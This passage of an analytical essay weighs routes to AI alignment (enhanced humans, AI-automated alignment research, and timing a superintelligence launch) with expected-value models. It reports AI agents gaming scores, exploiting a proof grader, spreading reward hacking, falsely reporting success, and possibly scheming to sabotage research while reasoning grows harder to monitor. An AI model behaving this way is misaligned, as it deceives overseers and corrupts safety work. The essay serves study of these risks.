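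Benson-Tilsen replies in part 1 that if society steers its brightest people into dangerous research, that is itself a major source of risk, and very hard to fix without more brainpower. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. Brighter people would be useful for reforming society, but they might not choose to do so, or might not finish before others of their generation had built the AI.

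A better reply is that smarter developers would understand the danger and stop. Hardly any of them want everyone to die, and people who easily follow an argument to its conclusion may find it harder to ignore. However, bright people are still joining AI companies despite years of public warnings (part 2). A commenter adds that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter concludes that intelligence may have surprisingly little to do with good strategic judgement.

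That evidence is weaker than it looks, because almost nobody of any IQ works on the problem. A more useful comparison would be whether very bright people are more common among those reducing the danger than among those creating it, but the comment has no figures for that. The comment is right to worry, though, that parents and companies can select only for traits that someone can measure, which in practice means IQ. Part 2 compares the result to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength but not the self-control.

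So the size of the increase matters. If selection raised a group's average IQ by 7 points without changing its spread, IQs above 145 would be about four times as common in that group. This would produce many more people like today's best AI researchers, but no one beyond today's range. If Dai is right about the threshold, that wouldn't be enough to solve alignment. Much larger gains could make alignment possible, but the new researchers would still have to solve it before someone else built unaligned AI.

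### Could anyone trust the enhanced people?

*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (Beren, 2025) argues that enhanced people would pose an alignment problem of their own. Humans have selfish drives, power tends to corrupt them, and some are sociopaths. Developers can read much of an AI's reasoning, return it to an earlier version, retrain it and copy the one that turned out well, but nobody can do any of this to a person. An experiment on how genes affect character would also take about 20 years, and there are no existing people at the extremes to learn from.

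Yudkowsky and Soares think this problem is manageable. Modestly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and basic emotions as everyone else, so their motives would be far less alien than an AI's. They recommend starting with people who are visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly and having them work in a well-designed institution. They accept that a power grab would still be a reasonable worry.

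Much of this disagreement is about scale. Beren imagines spending $1 trillion a year to create about ten million enhanced people annually, who would soon run the economy. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a team of researchers. A team is much easier to supervise, and ordinary people would still hold most of the power. But nobody can select embryos by observing how altruistic they are. Part 2 also assumes the technology would be open to everyone, because restricting it to good people would be unworkable and unjust. The safeguard would then have to come later, when institutions decide whom to trust with the most dangerous work.

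Wide access has its own dangers. Parents or governments could select for obedience. A critic in the discussion under *New cause area* argues that people have repeatedly mistreated groups they considered genetically inferior, and would do so again if one country adopted enhancement and its neighbour banned it. Benson-Tilsen expects enhanced children to vary too much to form a distinct group, and wants the technology to be cheap and widespread partly for this reason. The child also can't consent to being enhanced. Most of these harms, though serious, would fall short of an existential catastrophe, so they lower s only a little in the break-even model.

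### Waiting for the children to grow up

A child born tomorrow will not be doing alignment research for at least 20 years, and Beren expects developing the technology to take another 15 to 30. A more hopeful estimate, in the discussion under part 2, is that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong methods technically possible within 5 to 10 years. AI may speed up the laboratory work, but children would still take as long to grow up.

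Suppose enhancement takes 10 years to develop and the first enhanced children take another 20 to grow up, so they start work as researchers in 30 years. Suppose alignment is hard, with a 5% chance of success by the direct route and a 40% chance with the researchers' help. Enhancement also carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. If the researchers arrive in time, the chance of success is 0.95 × 40%, or 38%, a gain of 33 percentage points. The table multiplies that gain by the chance that advanced AI hasn't arrived first.

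| Chance each year that advanced AI arrives | Chance it hasn't arrived after 30 years | Expected gain | Expected gain if the researchers take 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 18 points | 13 points |
| 5% | 21% | 7 points | 3 points |
| 10% | 4% | 1.4 points | 0.3 points |

With a 10% chance each year, AI is more likely than not to arrive within seven years. That is close to the emulation memo's forecast of human-level AI within five to ten years. Enhancement has very little value on such a short timeline.

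Assuming a constant annual chance of AI arriving may be too pessimistic, though. Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody should be more than 80% confident that AI will arrive within 15 years. At 80% confidence, a constant annual chance implies a 4% chance that AI takes more than 30 years. But if the remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that current methods stall, the chance could be 15% or more. Enhancement would help mainly if current methods stall or AI is banned.

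A ban could make a large difference. Suppose advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year without a ban and a 2% chance with one, and governments have a 20% chance of imposing a lasting ban now. The chance that the researchers arrive in time then rises from 4% to about 14%, and the expected gain rises from 1.4 points to nearly 5. If the ban were certain, the gain would be 18 points.

Yudkowsky and Soares support enhancing human intelligence only if the companies racing to build superintelligence are shut down first, a step that people who dislike enhancement can also support. They write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", because even people well beyond Einstein's level would need years or decades of work after growing up, and probably couldn't align superintelligence in the middle of an arms race. They consider enhancement the most promising use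 of the time a shutdown would provide, though they are unsure it would work and want people to explore other options too. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, their appeal to biotechnology researchers and funders, adds that smarter people might also be better at designing treaties and institutions, which would help even if they never solved alignment.

In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a gene-editing researcher says the most likely solution to alignment is still for smart people to work on it now rather than wait for enhancement, but that it would be unfortunate to get a pause and have no plan for using it. Preparation would have to start early, because on the schedule above, a ten-year pause would end at about the time the first enhanced children were born. *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026) describes a fund that planned to give only $2–4 million this year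 to human enhancement of all kinds, at most 2% of the lowest estimate of what strong methods would cost.

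## Would AI that does alignment research be a good intermediate step?

AI that does alignment research has a large advantage over emulated or enhanced researchers because early versions already exist. AI companies will probably build more capable versions whether or not anyone thinks of them as a stepping stone. If these systems do the research well, alignment could keep pace with an industry that increasingly uses AI to build AI. But people would have to rely on them before anyone knows how to align AI in general, so this approach could fail because the systems themselves are misaligned.

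### The plan, step by step

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, set out a typical version of the plan. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and they describe the plan in order to criticise it:

1. Developers build an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, which can write code, run experiments and design safety tests. They check that it isn't "scheming", or secretly pursuing a hidden goal.
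2. Many copies of this agent work with human researchers on ways to align a slightly more capable successor.
3. The team combines its findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is reassuring enough, the developers release the successor, and it joins the team that works on the next one.

In the early rounds, people choose the research questions and write the safety assessment. In later rounds, the agents increasingly do both, and people become more like a funding body that reads reports from its grant holders.

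Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* focuses on the point where AI can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls such an AI an alignment "minimum viable product", a term he takes from Leike. It need not be superintelligent, and people can still supervise it. Carlsmith treats "hand-off", when humans no longer contribute anything to the safety or quality of the research, as a separate decision.

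### Carlsmith's case for AI labour

The case for using AI to do alignment research starts with how fast AI could advance. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith expects capable AI to help people build still more capable AI, which could make progress extremely fast. If alignment research still depends on a small number of slow humans, he expects disaster unless alignment is fairly easy or people hold AI back for a long time. He doubts they will do so for long enough.

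Carlsmith also argues that the plan is at least as promising as doing without AI's help. He used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking whether humans could work out, unaided, how to align a superintelligence, but he now thinks this was the wrong question. Aligning an AI that does alignment research as well as a human is no harder than aligning a superintelligence, so anyone who could align a superintelligence could also align the AI researcher, and would then have its help. People who could never align a superintelligence directly might still be able to align the AI researcher.

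This argument is correct, but it guarantees success only in the easy world, where people don't need the help. In the hard world, humans can't align a superintelligence unaided, and the argument doesn't establish whether they could align a human-level AI researcher. Carlsmith thinks aligning the researcher would be much easier than aligning a superintelligence, though he acknowledges that people dispute this. Most of the case for this stepping stone depends on how much easier it is.

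The plan also depends on what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to improve safety greatly but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. Developers have to stay there long enough to benefit, and he isn't sure they can. They have to tell good research from bad, but alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train AI on and few experts to judge new work. They also have to either prevent scheming or get useful work in spite of it, and give safety research enough computing power, staff and time.

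Carlsmith therefore doesn't offer the plan as a substitute for slowing down. He thinks frantic alignment research in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous, even with good AI researchers. But automated research could be useful even if it never solved alignment, because it could produce evidence that alignment is too hard and so help persuade people to stop.

### Using AI on a problem of unknown difficulty

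The main objection is that nobody knows how capable an AI must be to solve alignment. The plan works only if an AI can be that capable without being too dangerous to use. If alignment needs ideas that no living researcher could have, an AI that can have them may also be able to deceive its supervisors or escape from them. Developers could then find that every AI strong enough to help is unsafe.

People who accept this objection think humans must make radical progress on alignment before AI can safely contribute much. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders also doubt that today's humans can make that progress.

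One reply is that the AI might not need ideas beyond human reach. This is a good reply if alignment just takes a lot of work, because thousands of fast AI researchers as capable as today's best humans could do in months what would otherwise take decades. But if alignment requires more ability than anyone has, as in Dai's example, these AI researchers would help only if they could safely build more capable ones.

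Carlsmith also argues that an AI capable of taking control would be capable of expert-level alignment research, because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem itself to make its successors share its goals. If he is right, somebody would probably have an AI able to do the research before any takeover. But the two abilities could arrive almost together, and having an AI that could do the research but not take control would be of little use if that period lasted only a few weeks.

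His last reply, about the burden of proof, is that refusing to use AI for alignment would mean giving up the most powerful tool available before anyone had seriously tried it. This is convincing for AI that is plainly too weak to take over, because trying it risks little and people learn from the attempt. It is less convincing for the later rounds, when the AI might be dangerous and people would be relying on its judgement.

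### What AI researchers have done so far

In 2025 there were already signs that AI could produce research that looked better than it was. Bowkis and colleagues cite work by Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi, who tested language models on easy mathematical conjectures and got some proofs that were convincing but false.

In the experiments of 2026, AI agents worked on whole research problems. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a small-scale version of the problem of supervising AI smarter than oneself. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the task is to train a stronger model from those labels. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

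Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on data about which chat replies people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so persistence partly explains their success. Even so, this is a very large improvement on an open research problem.

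The methods did not always work in new settings. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a full-sized Claude model with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they implemented the method badly.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the hidden correct labels. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they no longer needed the weak model's labels. When the researchers blocked some of these tricks, the agents found others.

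In a larger experiment in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) asked Claude agents to fix ten known faults in small AI models, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, tested it, read the others' results and tried again. They had to improve the model's scores on several safety tests at once without making it less capable.

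The agents closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for cheating on tasks) of the gap to a perfect score. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the researchers' proposals closed 20%.

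That comparison is unfair to the humans, who couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents tried more than 150 methods in a single run. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller gap than the one between the averages. More surprisingly, agents did no better when Chen and colleagues started them off with a human researcher's idea. For problems like these, human guidance may already add little beyond the choice of tests.

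The same project included a small trial of the plan's central step, in which a weaker AI aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released.

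This is encouraging for the early rounds. But it covers only the ten faults the tests measure, and Anthropic didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training. People also already knew how to align the stronger model reasonably well, so they could tell whether Sonnet 5 had succeeded. In later rounds of the plan, nobody will have a properly aligned version to compare with.

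### Proofs, experiments and judgement

The agents did well on problems with a score. Mathematical proofs written in a formal language offer something better than a score, because a computer can check every step. A false proof fails however persuasive it sounds, so people could use a proof even from an AI they didn't trust. An AI can also make thousands of attempts, and no human has to follow the argument.

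However, the checker must be sound. tbreak, a technology site, describes a 2026 experiment in which a swarm of AI agents worked on proof problems. After the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems, one found a flaw in the automatic grader, which then accepted fake proofs for the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents exposed the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the fakes.

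The theorem must also be the right one. To prove that an AI is safe, someone would first have to express "this AI won't turn against people" in mathematics, then argue that the formula captures what they meant. A proof checker can't verify that argument. Formal proof can still help with parts of the problem, such as showing that the software confining an AI has no flaw of a particular kind.

Most alignment research has no such check. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the part that resembles biology or physics, where experiments can correct mistakes. He worries more about conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers to look for or whether an overall safety case is sound. As in philosophy, people can only think and argue about these questions, and they often never agree.

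Bowkis and colleagues think that the experiments also require hard judgements. An agent that tests a model for scheming has to decide which behaviour to look for, how realistic to make the scenario and what the result means. The agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human would probably not make this mistake or think to look for it.

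They seem right about this. The agents in the August experiment could rely on the benchmarks because people had already made the difficult judgements when choosing them. Carlsmith's distinction is still useful, though, since an experiment can expose a bad judgement if someone thinks to run it.

### Research that looks right but isn't

Even a research AI that isn't hostile could lead to catastrophe by producing work that convinces everyone and is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think this is a bigger danger with AI research than with human research, for several reasons. Training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The AI's mistakes may also be unlike those that reviewers have learned to expect. And there will be far more research to review, so reviewers will be under pressure to rush.

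Current models sometimes misreport their work when a task is too hard. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People catch these cases fairly easily because they know that the tasks are impossible, but nobody knows in advance which alignment problems are impossible.

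Even correct studies can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose that ten studies all find the next model safe, and that each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%. Copies of one model share the same training and tend to make the same assumptions, so a thousand studies by those copies may provide little more evidence than a few.

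Other sciences have recovered from worse mistakes. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travels through an "aether", and they dropped the idea after experiments contradicted it. In alignment, however, a falsely reassuring assessment could lead developers to release a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

Carlsmith proposes using AI first on research that experiments can check, and directing much of that research at finding better ways to check the rest. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reach those results with the AI's help. If they could, the same techniques might let people judge alignment research that they couldn't judge on their own. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, so they and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how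 likely such experiments are to be enough.

### How cheating spreads

The plan calls for large teams of agents that build on one another's findings, as the agents did with the fake proofs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how this affects their behaviour. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

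In the first experiment, only 7% of the agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, about a third of the agents that saw them in the team's records still cheated.

Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. Only 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 after a second. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

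In an alignment project, an invalid shortcut that passed an automatic check could therefore become the whole team's method. Hundreds of studies might then share one flaw, and shared flaws make a safety assessment most misleading. Developers could reduce the danger by keeping some teams separate and deleting rejected work from shared records. Replacing agents might also help. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat then cheated on a new problem, compared with 39% of fresh agents that took over with only such an agent's notes. But 32% of agents that had never seen a teammate cheat also cheated.

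These were coding problems, not alignment research, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that bad behaviour has also spread between agents in real incidents, but it is not yet clear how strongly. However, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If it is as honest on harder work, developers could avoid much of the problem by choosing the right model.

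### If the AI works against its users

A scheming AI would be much more dangerous than a careless one. It could put flaws in the research where reviewers were least likely to look, or hold back good ideas while appearing to try. Scientific reviewers have rarely had to deal with colleagues who want the whole field to fail. A scheming AI could also pass its goals on to its successor, so that one early failure would corrupt every later round of research.

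Carlsmith sees three ways to avoid this. The first AI able to do expert research may not be a schemer, particularly if it arrives soon and resembles current models, which he thinks are very unlikely to be scheming. If it would scheme by default, people may be able to detect and prevent the scheming. As a last resort, they could confine a suspected schemer and use only the work they can check thoroughly. He calls this option scary and says the first response should be to look for another plan.

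Detecting misbehaviour currently depends heavily on models writing out their reasoning. In the August experiment, Anthropic used a monitor to check about 1,600 records of agents' work and found attempted cheating in 39. The company was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most cases, because Opus 4.8's misbehaviour still tended to appear in its reasoning. It warned that this might not be true of later models.

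By December, that warning looked well founded. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The alternative is to examine what happens inside the model, as Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic does. The team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to developing tools that could improve safety within 18 months. Some of these tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. But Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. So developers are losing one way of detecting a scheming research AI before the other is ready to replace it.

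### If it speeds up the wrong research

Even if the AI is honest and its research is sound, it could, like enhanced people, speed up AI development more than alignment. Suppose that without AI's help, a solution to alignment would take eight years and dangerous AI would take ten. If AI makes alignment research three times as fast but capabilities research five times as fast, dangerous AI arrives first, after two years, and the solution comes about eight months later.

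There is good reason to expect such a difference. Capabilities researchers can often measure success with a single number, and AI agents do best on problems of that kind. They can also learn from failure, since a bad training run usually wastes only time and money. Carlsmith replies that AI companies also need to automate work that is hard to evaluate, so they have a strong commercial reason to solve the problem. He concedes that they might solve it too late, after AI-accelerated capabilities research has used up most of the available time.

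The difference matters less if developers choose to use AI mainly for safety. Anthropic will bar each new frontier model from research on more powerful AI for 14 days after training, but will allow safety research, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, a Russian news report. Two weeks is long enough to run five experiments like the one with Sonnet 5 in sequence, but probably much too short for research that depends on slow human judgement.

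### AI with no goals of its own

Some researchers hope to avoid scheming by building AI that doesn't pursue goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, but would not act in the world. It might suggest why a training method fails, and people would decide what to do next. Without goals, it would have no motive for sabotage, though it could still be wrong.

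Carlsmith describes a less drastic approach, in which no single AI needs to share the long-term aim of the alignment research it contributes to. Developers could give each AI a short task, judge it on that task alone and tell it little about the wider project. Such an AI would still act, so it would be more useful than one that only answers questions, but also easier to push towards dangerous behaviour. Carlsmith also mentions using a narrow scientific AI to develop brain emulation, which would combine two of the stepping stones.

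Hubinger's estimates somewhat support these designs, because he considers text prediction alone much less dangerous than training on long tasks that reward gathering power. An AI that only predicts and explains would avoid most of that danger.

The obvious objection is that people will turn such systems into agents. A short program could query the AI for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, report the result and repeat. The combined system would pursue the goal even though the AI itself had no goals.

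Developers would have good reason to make these AIs agents, because agents are more useful. Wen and colleagues found that their agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed research procedure than when they could decide what to try next. A developer that used its AI only to answer questions would probably fall behind one that let it run experiments.

Even if the objection is right, the design could still be safe when people use it as intended. A careful developer could use a Scientist AI for alignment research and publish the results, which would help even developers who are building agents. But the design can't stop those developers from building agents, so it protects the world only if the research succeeds in time or if governments restrict agents while permitting tools. Carlsmith lists such a restriction as a separate possible milestone.

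Some people also think that no AI can do first-rate science without long-term goals and an understanding of its own situation. Carlsmith points out that this view implies strong predictions about which kinds of science people can get from AI that isn't scheming. The 2026 experiments are mild evidence against the view, since the agents did useful research and their known misbehaviour was aimed at getting higher scores. But the research was not first-rate science, which is what the view is about.

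Even a Scientist AI's safety would depend on how hard alignment is. Developers would still have to know that training had produced a system without goals, rather than one that had learned to hide them. The harder alignment is, the less they can rely on training having done so.

### How much depends on alignment difficulty?

The safety of this stepping stone depends much more on alignment difficulty than the safety of the other two candidates does. In the earlier example, the research AI was worthwhile only if the hard world was at least 74% likely, because people had only a 15% chance of getting through the research AI stage safely in that world. That 15% can combine two very different cases.

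Alignment might be hard even for AI of human ability, in which case the plan probably fails in its first round. Or it might become hard only when AI can do things that people can't check, in which case the research AI would be fairly safe and could help when people needed it. Suppose the chance of getting through safely is 5% in the first case and 85% in the second, with the example's other figures unchanged.

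| If alignment is hard, chance that it is hard only beyond human level | Average chance of getting through safely in the hard world | How likely the hard world must be for the research AI to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 93% |
| 25% | 25% | 36% |
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 75% | 65% | 12% |

Two people who agree about how likely alignment is to be hard can still disagree completely about this plan if they disagree about when it becomes hard. The good behaviour of most current models suggests that alignment becomes hard late, but the security incidents of 2026 are a reason to doubt this. It seems reasonable to put the chance that it becomes hard late at about even, and at those odds the plan looks attractive.

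But these figures assume that people who get through the research AI stage safely then have a 40% chance of success in the hard world. Convincing but wrong research would lower that chance. If it fell to 20%, the threshold in the third row would rise from 18% to 42%. If it fell to 10%, the research AI would be worse than the direct route in both worlds. The difficulty of alignment therefore weakens the case for the plan in two ways, by making the AI harder to trust and its research harder to check.

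Carlsmith complains that many approaches to alignment amount to a plan to die if the problem is hard. His own plan does better if alignment becomes hard late, or if the AI finds convincing evidence of danger and people stop. It also fails if alignment is hard from the start and nobody notices.

The calculation leaves out an important consideration in the plan's favour. If companies are going to build human-level AI anyway, the direct route also includes the danger from its existence. The only remaining choice is whether to use it for alignment research, which is worthwhile unless false reassurance or faster AI development outweighs the benefit. For a government that could stop companies from building human-level AI, the full danger still counts. The plan is therefore much better as advice to a company already competing to build such AI than as a reason to let that competition continue.

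## When is it better to wait and learn more?

All three candidates look good or bad depending on how hard alignment is, so finding that out first would help people decide whether to commit to any of them. But while people wait, other dangers continue, the old and the sick keep dying, and some opportunities pass. Waiting makes sense only if what people learn is worth more than what is lost in the meantime.

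### What knowing the answer would be worth

The value of information is how much learning something before choosing improves the expected outcome. In the earlier example of two equally likely worlds, the direct route succeeds 50% of the time and the original stepping stone 58%, so someone who has to choose now should take the stepping stone. Someone who first learned which world they were in would go directly in the easy world, with a 95% chance of success, and take the stepping stone in the hard one, with a 34% chance. That averages 64.5%, so the knowledge raises the chance of success by about six percentage points.

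Learning how hard alignment is helps only if it turns out to be easy, because people can then skip the stepping-stone technology and avoid a 15% risk that would have brought almost no benefit. If alignment is hard, they would have pursued the technology anyway.

Suppose each year of waiting removes 1% of the remaining chance of success. After about ten years, the informed person's chance has fallen from 64.5% to the 58% available at the start, so full knowledge justifies a delay of up to about ten years. That limit drops to five years if each year removes 2%, and to two years if it removes 5%.

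The answer also depends on what the person believes to begin with:

| Chance that alignment is hard | Gain from knowing for certain | Delay worth accepting, at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 points | 3 years |
| 30% | 8.7 points | 12 years |
| 50% | 6.3 points | 10 years |
| 70% | 3.8 points | 7 years |
| 90% | 1.3 points | 3 years |

Learning more is most useful near 30%, where the two routes look equally good. People who are confident either way would rarely learn anything that changed their plans.

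Knowing the difficulty of alignment also helps little if there is no good way to act on it. For the research AI that people had only a 15% chance of surviving in the hard world, if the easy and hard worlds are equally likely, learning which one is real raises the chance of survival by half a percentage point. The gain is small because building that AI first barely helps even where alignment is hard.

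### Partial knowledge

Nobody will learn for certain how hard alignment is, but suppose people can run a test that is right 80% of the time in either world. If it points to the easy world, the chance that alignment is hard falls from 50% to 20%, which is below the 30% threshold, so they should go directly. If it points to the hard world, they should take the stepping stone. Overall they succeed about 60% of the time, a gain of two percentage points.

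| Accuracy of the test | Gain at even odds | Delay worth accepting, at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3 points | 10 years |
| 90% | 4.2 points | 7 years |
| 80% | 2.1 points | 3½ years |
| 70% | 0.04 points | 4 weeks |
| 60% | None | None |

A test's value falls much faster than its accuracy. A test that is right 60% of the time provides some information, but even its most reassuring result leaves a 40% chance that alignment is hard, which is high enough that people would still pursue the stepping-stone technology.

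Much of the available evidence is this weak. With the likelihoods assumed earlier, seeing steady improvement from one model to the next lowers someone's probability from 50% to 44%, which isn't enough by itself to change the decision. Four independent observations of this kind would lower it below 30%, but successive models from the same few companies aren't independent.

The value of waiting also depends on which errors a test makes. Failures of alignment methods are more informative than successes, so a realistic test might expose the problem in half of the worlds where alignment is hard and raise a false alarm in only 5% of those where it is easy. Someone who starts with a 20% probability that alignment is hard gains 2.4 points from this test, enough to justify about three years' delay, because a failure would persuade them to pursue the stepping stone. Someone who starts at 50% gains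 nothing, because they already favour the stepping stone and a pass only lowers their estimate to 34%, which is too high to change their mind. Waiting for evidence of failure, the easiest kind to get, is therefore more useful to optimists than to moderate pessimists, who would need convincing good news to change course.

### Keeping the choice open

Knowledge that arrives later is useful only if people can still act on it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out what this implies for irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley for a dam. A government that leaves the valley alone this year can still build the dam next year, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, waiting has an extra benefit, which economists call option value. A planner who compares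 only the average benefits of the two choices will miss this and build too readily.

The same mistake is possible with AI. Someone who gives the hard world a 20% chance would expect the direct route to succeed 77% of the time and the stepping stone 73%. Between those two, they should go directly. But if they could learn which world they were in within a year, and waiting lowered the chance of success by 1%, then waiting would succeed 82% of the time, five points more than going directly, because they could choose the route after learning the answer.

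Launching a superintelligence is about as irreversible as a decision can be. Stepping-stone technologies vary in how far they can be reversed. A developer can stop using a research AI, provided that it is still under control. An emulation programme can close, but it cannot take back what it has published about how brains learn. A society can stop enhancing embryos, but the enhanced people already born will remain. If a project can be divided into stages, people should start with those that teach them the most and commit them the least. This is another reason to map the hypothalamus before attempting a whole brain.

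### When delay closes options

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument supports whichever choice keeps more options open, which isn't always waiting. On the earlier schedule, enhanced researchers start work 30 years after the project begins. If advanced AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that they start before it arrives is 21%. If people first spend five years finding out whether they need such researchers, that chance drops to 17%, and the expected gain in the hard world falls from 7 points to 5.5. Developing the methods straight away and deciding later whether to use them would keep the option open while committing people only to the research.

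Bostrom lists several ways a pause in AI development could leave people with worse choices. If the pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. A pause might also never end, because the people in charge may always be of an age and state of health that makes waiting attractive.

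Waiting also fails to keep a choice open if a rival can take it away in the meantime. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan points out that standard option theory predicts delay under extreme uncertainty, yet the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race in which each side wants to move first.

### When to stop waiting

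Waiting gives people time to make the technology safer as well as to learn more. The rule described earlier for this case comes from Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom builds on. Under that rule, people should wait until the chance of a safe launch is growing, relative to its current size, at a rate no higher than the background risk.

If research reduces the risk from AI at a steady rate r, and the background risk of extinction is k a year, the rule gives a simple ceiling. Launch when the risk from AI has fallen to

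k / (k + r).

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105. With a background risk of 1% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to about 9%. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, that threshold drops to just under 1%.

The same rule counts learning as a second source of improvement. Suppose someone thinks the two worlds are equally likely and has a 10% chance each year of discovering which one they are in. Each year of waiting then adds an expected 0.6 percentage points to their 58% chance of success. That is a proportional gain of about 1.1%, just enough to justify waiting if the background risk is 1%, but not if it is 2%.

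### The interests of people now alive

Binder's rule counts only whether humanity survives. Bostrom instead asks what would maximize the life expectancy of people alive today. On that view, the background danger is much larger, because nearly all of them will die within a century.

In his simplest comparison, launching superintelligence extends life expectancy at any risk below 97%. This assumes that an average person has 40 years left now and would have 1,400 after a successful launch. The 40 years is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. The 1,400 years is how long people would live on average if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year.

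Once timing is a choice, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the present death rate of 2.5% a year and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. This is nearly Binder's formula with ordinary mortality in place of extinction. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, people now alive should accept a risk of about 19%, compared with Binder's 1% to 9%.

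The best wait also depends on how fast research makes the launch safer. Suppose an immediate launch would carry an 80% risk:

| Fall in the risk each year | Best wait for people now alive |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | None |
| 1% | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. In the second row, the launch after 14 years would still carry a 69% risk of killing everyone, by the formula.

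The results depend on how people value the future. If they discount later years of life by 3% a year, the wait in the second row grows from 14 years to 76, because centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 27 years.

### Racing to the harbour

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research progresses steadily. Before advanced AI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use its abilities in their research. In one of his scenarios, research removes 5% of the risk each year for the five years before the system is ready. Once the system is ready, the rate rises to 70% a year for three and a half months, then falls to 25% a year for the following year.

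At those rates, the first 16 months of work with the real system cut the risk by almost half, as much as 12 years of earlier research. If the initial risk is 50%, the best plan is to pause for those 16 months and then launch. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": if people could also get the system five years sooner, they should do so and still pause.

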